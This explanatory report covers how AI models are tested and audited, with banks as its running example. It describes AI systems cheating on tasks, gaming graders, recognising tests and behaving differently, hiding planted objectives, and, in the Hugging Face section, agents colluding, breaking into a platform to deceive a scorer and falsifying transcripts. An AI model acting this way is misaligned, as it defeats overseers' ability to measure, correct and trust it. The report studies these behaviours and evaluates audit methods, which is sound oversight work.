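METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimates are so far apart because the model cheated on several of the long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes two honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above 50%, so whether the model's horizon extends to tasks of that length depends on the scoring rule.

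Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 provides some evidence of this. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) After improving its method for detecting cheating, Anthropic found 11 more unintended solutions on a web-search benchmark. When it reran those problems with the leaked answers removed, the model still solved eight. The corrected score was 86.57%, down from 86.81%.

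In that case the correction hardly mattered, but nobody could have known this from the original score. A tester needs full transcripts to see how a model got its results and to rescore them if the rules change. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal a plan to cheat. But METR can count only the cheating it detects, so its estimate of 11.3 hours may include successful cheating that it missed.

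METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. If a bank used the model to write software, the model might also cheat on the bank's own tests, so code could pass them without working properly.

### Models that recognise a test

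Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation to see what it does. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. The system was about to dispense it automatically, and no pharmacist was on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour in the test would be. It concluded that it should alert someone but not intervene itself. That may well be right, but the tester cannot tell whether the model would do the same if it believed the patient was real.

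Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the assumption that use resembles the test, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour in response, so testers have to investigate detection and behaviour change separately.

There is strong evidence that models can detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models from four families. For each layer, the researchers fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the activations meant to be higher for test prompts than for prompts from ordinary use. At the best layer of every model, the test prompt scored higher in more than 70% of comparisons with an ordinary prompt, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the activations contain information about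 the difference, but not that the models use it. A probe might also respond to some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their subjects.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed models real deployment data and synthetic reproductions of it, and asked them to tell the two apart. Claude Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. When nobody asked, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of its runs. These results, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, suggest that counting how often a model mentions a test can greatly underestimate how often it could recognise one.

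The Institute also gave each model transcripts in which the model had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, and observed whether it continued. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), and Mythos 5 in 13.6%. If the samples were independent and representative of real use, the true rate for Opus 5 would be below about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But the Institute writes that it cannot be confident the result represents real use, since the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour without mentioning it.

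Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were more deceptive when prompts resembled a benchmark than in natural conversations, and the gap was larger for larger models. A tester who knows that a model can recognise a test therefore does not know in which direction to correct the result.

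### Measuring recognition from the inside

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, a developer can try to weaken it and run the same tests again. Anthropic examined evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and used the same general method on Opus 4.6 a few months later. The researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of similar prompts and subtracted one from the other:

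test direction = activations for "undergoing testing" − activations for "having a conversation"

They then weakened this direction at every layer while the model took its usual safety tests. If the model behaved worse, its recognition of the test had probably been improving the results. Because any interference with a model might change its behaviour, they repeated the experiment with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and one leaving.

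Weakening the direction shown above moderately increased misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, especially cooperation with harmful requests. The model also mentioned less often that it was being tested. Three other directions related to testing or fiction had much smaller effects, as did the unrelated ones. Anthropic gives two possible interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also wonder this in real life, and the original results would be about right.

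The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because both predict worse behaviour when the researchers weaken the direction. It also depends on the researchers having found the right direction. If the model represents tests in several ways and they weaken only one, the model could still recognise a test, and this could affect the results.

Anthropic measured test recognition more extensively in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same model. It used probes, asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been a test, and used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into short descriptions. All three methods showed high rates of recognition, with higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, such as one in which the tester asks a purchasing assistant to buy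 material for nuclear weapons.

However, the methods often gave different results for individual conversations. The probes indicated that the model found scenarios built from real programming sessions about as suspicious as actual use, while the other two methods indicated that it found them markedly more suspicious. Anthropic says that the methods may measure different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed. A tester using only the probes would have judged these scenarios realistic enough.

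Anthropic reports that interfering with the model's recognition of tests generally had limited effects on its behaviour. The company remains fairly confident that its tests would detect major problems, partly because earlier models behaved in use much as the tests had predicted. This record is better evidence than another test would be, but it covers earlier models and mostly ordinary situations. Anthropic has no comparable transcripts from real use for the most dangerous scenarios, so it cannot tell whether the model would be just as suspicious in a real one. If it would be, its suspicion in the test would matter less.

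Models may also learn during training to think about whoever scores their answers. In some of Mythos 5's programming exercises, signs of this became more common as training went on. When Anthropic weakened the corresponding directions, the model earned lower scores and used certain phrases less often, such as declarations that it was following the user's instructions. The effects were mostly superficial. Signs that the model was thinking about a grader were much rarer in transcripts of real use, so it evidently distinguished between training and real use.

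A case from Claude Opus 5 shows why these measurements matter for a bank. The model was checking expenses, and one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the autoencoder's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final report gave a total that counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

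Anthropic found this case by searching transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The description might also be wrong. But the report did contain the error, and a person who read only the model's reasoning would have expected a note about the overlap.

### The record a tester needs

A score is much more useful if the tester can show how she got it. For a bank's test of a chatbot with document search, the record might look like this made-up one:

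| Item | Entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Staff wrote 400 questions in May; the vendor has agreed not to train on them but has not disclosed its earlier training data | Leaked or outdated questions |
| Transcripts | All 400 conversations, with searches, retrieved documents and any chain of thought the vendor supplies | Cheating and scoring errors |
| Model version | Version of June 3; tested again after the update of July 9 | Results that no longer apply |
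| Tools and settings | The bank's opening instruction, document search on, vendor's filters on, high reasoning effort | Differences between the test and actual use |
| Internal access | None | Why the model answered as it did, if the bank had such access |

The UK AI Security Institute's report on Opus 5 gives much of this information. It states that the Institute tested a pre-release version at a high reasoning setting, with access to the full chain of thought and without external safety filters. The Institute also reran its tests on the final versions of the older models, which makes the comparison fairer. A bank that uses Opus 5 with filters should not expect exactly the same behaviour, but it can see how its setup differs from the one tested.

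Test settings can affect a result even when the model stays the same. METR believes the wording of its instructions and of the prompts in its test software can influence how often a model cheats. Someone who repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation with different prompts might get a different time horizon, and would need METR's exact prompts to find out why.

A bank can keep most of this record itself, although it depends on the vendor to identify the model version and announce updates. It cannot supply the last item, which requires access to the model's internals. The bank doesn't need that access to check whether the chatbot quotes the right fee, because it can compare the answer with the current price list. Internal access becomes important when the same good result could have two causes with different consequences. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests during a test might always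 refuse them, or might refuse them only when it suspects it is being tested.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. But if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers cannot rule this out with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to internal systems.

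### Whether more testing can replace inspection

A bank might reply that it does not need internal access if it tests the system more widely and monitors it in use, just as drug regulators keep watching for side effects after they approve a medicine. This is a practical version of the argument that proven reliability is enough.

Monitoring has a big advantage over testing because it observes real customers and their questions, and it covers far more cases. A test of 3,000 questions would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one answer in a million, but a chatbot that gives a million answers a day will make that mistake about once a day. If the mistake triggers an automatic alarm, the bank will probably know about it within three days.

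If no alarm flags the fault, a person has to notice it. Employees who read 2,000 of the million answers each day can expect to find it only once every 500 days. Complaints help, but many customers will not realise that an answer was wrong, and others will not bother to report it. Reports of drug side effects have a similar limitation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

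The bank's reply is convincing for faults that are fairly common, visible and easy to correct, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong fee or a fraud model holding too many genuine payments. The outcomes analysis in the April 2026 bank guidance likewise relies on judging a model by what happens. Developers can also catch some rare misbehaviour this way. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a million completions a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 incidents a day, but each would leave a trace in the logs.

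The reply is much weaker for loan refusals, because the bank doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it can test only for the improper influences it thinks of. Monitoring also comes too late for a rare failure that can't be undone. An agent that handles large transfers correctly for a year can still send one to a fraudster, and the bank may learn of the fault only after the money is gone.

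A larger test does not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. Asking 30,000 questions instead of 3,000 reduces the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but if the model treats all 30,000 as a test, the new limit is no more informative about real use than the old one. Monitoring avoids this problem only if the model behaves the same whether or not it expects someone to check its work.

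Internal measurements can provide evidence about these cases that testing cannot, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace it. Anthropic's own methods give conflicting results on which conversations its model took for tests. When neither testing nor inspection settles the question, the bank can still limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve an agent's large transfers.

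## Auditing a model and the company that runs it

A bank that cannot look inside a vendor's model, or test everything the model might do, can still rely on someone else's examination of the model or the vendor. That examination is an audit if the examiner is independent of the builders, uses criteria set beforehand, and keeps evidence that another person could check. A test doesn't have to meet these conditions. For example, an engineer who asks her own chatbot 3,000 questions has tested it, even if she alone decides which answers are wrong and keeps no record of the results.

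Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish evaluating a system, which means measuring its properties, from verifying a claim about it. If a vendor claims that its chatbot quotes a wrong fee in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, an auditor would do both. She could ask the chatbot her own questions, and she could also find out who wrote the vendor's test questions, rerun a sample of them and confirm that the vendor tested the version its customers use. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's own internal audit department independent enough for this.

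They also write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for auditing the most advanced AI. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own published policies, but a company that promises little will pass easily.

### What opacity does to each step

An auditor agrees on the scope, obtains access, examines the system, reports a finding and follows up on it. Suppose she is checking a vendor's claim that its language model does not use applicants' names when it assesses loan applications.

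The audit's scope has to include whatever could make the claim false. The vendor may run a public version of the model, an older version and a version adapted for a particular bank, and a finding about the first may not hold for the others. The model may also use a search tool that looks up news about each applicant by name. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Because the system is opaque, she has to guess which parts might affect each other.

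The auditor may not know which records and model versions the vendor has, and she cannot ask for a test result she doesn't know exists. At lower levels of scrutiny, she largely has to trust that the vendor has shown her everything relevant.

An auditor can examine the model by changing the names on a set of applications and comparing the recommendations. This becomes harder when the system includes search tools or several agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said that the result has more sources of variation each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several agents.

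The finding should claim no more than the evidence supports. The auditor could report that, in 2,000 applications, changing the name altered the recommendation no more often than rerunning the same application did. Saying that the model disregards names would be too strong. She should also list what she left out and any access the vendor refused.

If the auditor finds that names affect the model's decisions, the vendor may train the model on the examples she reported. The model could then pass a test on those examples and still respond to other names, so she needs to withhold some cases from the vendor for the second examination. Even a good result should expire when the vendor changes the model, and Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors record the model version and settings on which each finding depends.

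### What each kind of access permits

The argument about how much an auditor needs to see largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to her queries | Ask test questions, change one detail at a time, try to provoke failures |
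| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible token | Search for failures more efficiently |
| De facto white-box | An interface that runs her analyses on the model but does not let her copy the weights | Study activations, train the model further, calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, with no restriction on copying |
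| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, records of use | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without knowing who rated its answers during training, or have the complete training records but only be able to query the model.

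Casper and colleagues give several reasons for giving auditors more than query access. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. Developers often try to remove harmful abilities from a model, but training it on a small number of new examples can sometimes bring them back. An auditor with the weights can test for this by training the model a little further.

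Internal access could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of similar answers. An auditor could look for traces of an applicant's sex in the same way. She would probably find some, because the applicant's name is in the text, and would then have to determine whether the model used them.

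*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should require at least black-box access. Such access works with any type of model and lets the auditor try new cases instead of relying on past ones. The paper also argues that the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the model behaves the same when it detects a test.

The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can still be too little to support a particular claim. Casper and colleagues' most useful recommendation for readers of an audit is that auditors disclose their access and methods. Without that information, readers can learn little from an auditor's statement that it found no problem.

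### Levels of assurance

An audit needs more than access to be convincing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how confident an auditor can be in her conclusion. An audit can reach a high level and still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
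| 2: moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas she did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, authority to examine any process | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

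At the first two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but is much less likely to detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for all the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described the third level as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. It gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

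Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a reason to want other evidence about how much auditing is worth its cost, though the levels are no less useful for interpreting a finding.

The proposal covers the companies that develop advanced models, not the banks that use them. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company using a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. An auditor could confirm that a bank reviews its chatbot's answers every week and still be unable to verify the vendor's account of how it trained the model.

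### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

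This shows that people can find an objective that a model has learned to hide. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of their tools from that of their skill, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents examine the same model instead, since agents can start each search without knowing the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flattered its users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective one penalised confessions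 directly.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under examination, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each model and set of tools.

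The most successful tools changed how the agent queried the model. One tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Another had it write the user's next message, and a third had it continue an answer the auditor had begun. In these situations, a model might reveal something it had learned to hide in ordinary answers. The tools helped only when a second language model wrote varied prompts for the agent.

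| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing the auditor's answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

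All of these tools except the last are black-box. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions. With the stronger method, the tools lowered average success by almost four percentage points. Shifting the activations towards honesty made audits worse because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads.

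One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one of the easier models, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. It succeeded in 8 runs when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down activations into features and showed some related to regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic staff.

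The agent often missed a behaviour even when it had good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the faking. An expert might have made the connection, so the results partly measure how well a small model uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help.

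The black-box tools also require more access than an ordinary customer may have. A chat window does not let someone write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's next message. A vendor could give an auditor both options without revealing any weights, which makes them a smaller concession than white-box access.

Other experiments support giving auditors internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite research in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after training inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only question it. An auditor should probably start with black-box tools when searching for an unknown behaviour, and use internal access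 when she suspects that the model hides its abilities or wants to know what a stage of training changed.

A clean result from any of these tools is not very reassuring. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls from 50% to only about 30%. Average success on the hardest group of models in *AuditBench* was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance would fall only to about 44%. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers instilled each one through narrow training.

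### The review of Apple Card lending

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the entrepreneur suspected a "black box" algorithm. Goldman Sachs, which made the card's credit decisions, was a bank chartered in New York, so the New York State Department of Financial Services regulated it. The department published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

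The regulator read several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. It also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints, and analysed the data by regression. It did not publish its equation, but a simple version might be

credit limit = b₀ + b₁ × (credit score) + b₂ × (income) + b₃ × (debt) + c × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

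The number c estimates how much more or less a woman receives than a man with the same score, income and debt. If women received $2,000 less on average but c was −$30, those three variables would account for nearly all the gap.

The New York State Department of Financial Services found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. The bank could name the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator.

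This is strong evidence of how women were treated overall, and the regulator could obtain it without understanding the model's computation. The analysis covered actual decisions, so the regulator did not have to establish that a test resembled real use.

An average can still hide a fault that affects few people. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly cut the limits of 4,000 of them by $1,000 each, the average for all women would fall by only $20. A neural network could learn such a pattern for one combination of variables, and an analyst would have to look at that group separately to notice it.

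The review is also less conclusive about the reasons for individual decisions. The factors the bank named were lawful and appeared consistent with its credit policy, but the report describes no test in which anyone changed those factors and reran the model. A regression that compares people with the same credit record also cannot show whether those records are fair. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledges that lawful variables such as income and credit history can reflect past discrimination.

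The regulator did criticise the company's lack of openness. The law required reasons only for refusals, so people approved with surprisingly low limits received none. At first they also had to wait six months to appeal, but the bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints became public. Apple and Goldman Sachs later added an explanation of credit terms to the card's website and started a programme for refused applicants, which had led to nearly 5,000 approvals by March 2021.

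### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

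Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions.

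Using the records, the team matched messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. This let it reconstruct how the agents had organised themselves and check much of their stated reasoning against their actions. METR concluded that the break-in seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the evaluation's automated scorer, which many agents were trying to deceive because their tasks were impossible. Nobody could have established this motive from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

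The visit was meant to last two days. In that time, the investigators saw only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much larger set. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the published account would have been less complete, even though OpenAI was cooperative.

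To check the larger set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can use this method when a company selects the records, if she has a second record to compare them with.

The agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, mostly in ways that were easy to notice. The investigators found no successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not rerun it under different conditions to test their explanations.

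There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, in one case initially missing a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

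The agreement also excluded some of the most important questions from the investigation: how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The report therefore describes one incident in detail but provides little information about OpenAI's safety practices as a whole. Outsiders cannot recheck most of it because the transcripts remain confidential.

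### Who can demand access

The New York regulator had legal authority over Goldman Sachs, but METR needed an invitation from OpenAI. Most audits of advanced models still depend on the developer's invitation.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can request documents and access to a model to evaluate the model. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors can help customers find out who does this work, but it does not by itself give anyone access to a company's records.

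Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported in October 2026 that U.S. regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. The following month, the OCC made documentation and auditability a component of its framework. A bank can answer questions about an agent's decisions from its own logs, but it cannot show an examiner the model's training records if it never received them.

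Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Its voluntary steps include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR notes that outside evaluators still lack uniform rules.

Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a stronger promise, to admit evaluators who would work inside the companies with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training and talk to staff instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first such evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

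OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. A six-person Apollo team will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence if the reasoning behind an attempt could go unnoticed.

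These terms are more specific than the accord's, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that they fall short of OpenAI's original promise. The evaluators receive models, data and records selected for each assessment's needs, whereas an employee could come across something that nobody had thought to include. The article still welcomes the agreements, partly because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

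### Trade secrets and security

A developer has legitimate reasons to restrict access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could benefit from knowing how the developer trained it. A model adapted for a bank may also have been trained on confidential customer records.

Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors who need full access work on the developer's premises, so that the model's weights never leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent from a field with higher stakes, as it employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Auditors could sign the same confidentiality agreements as staff. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

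An auditor can also work remotely if the developer runs her analyses on its own servers and returns only the results. She could first write and test them on a mock version of the model. The developer would have to limit what it returned, because some combinations of internal values would let her reconstruct the weights. This kind of access is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

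Supervising auditors can conflict with the purpose of an audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that proposals to prevent leaks include having the companies' employees observe evaluators at work. But Brundage and colleagues want to prevent a company from observing the auditor's tests, because the company could prepare its model for them. One solution might be to borrow the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions that it could influence. A security officer with no role in developing the model could supervise the auditor and keep the test questions from the developers.

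Secrecy is harder to reconcile with an audit when the auditor wants to publish, because readers may need information that the company considers a trade secret to judge a risk. Reuters reported that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve the full text.

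A redacted report can keep much of its value if the auditor explains how the redactions affect its findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions. METR reported that they had not, except where noted. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain how redactions limit a reader's ability to assess its findings, and bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Auditors can also give the full report to the company's board or a regulator and publish a shorter version, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

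### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays her or decides whether she can return. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

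METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. The credits covered the analysis but not its staff. METR also still needs good relations with companies. It writes that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this risk.

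Financial auditing offers partial remedies. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait a set period before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also propose that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but a specialised auditor could find this difficult because there are so few leading AI developers. For the highest levels of assurance, they recommend that funding come from someone other than the company under audit.

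Auditors also need employees to speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Under its agreement, Apollo can include information from conversations with employees in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

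Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees to report problems and a quick way to settle disputes over access. If a company still refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide. A vendor that withheld its training records could then not expect the same conclusion as one that released them.
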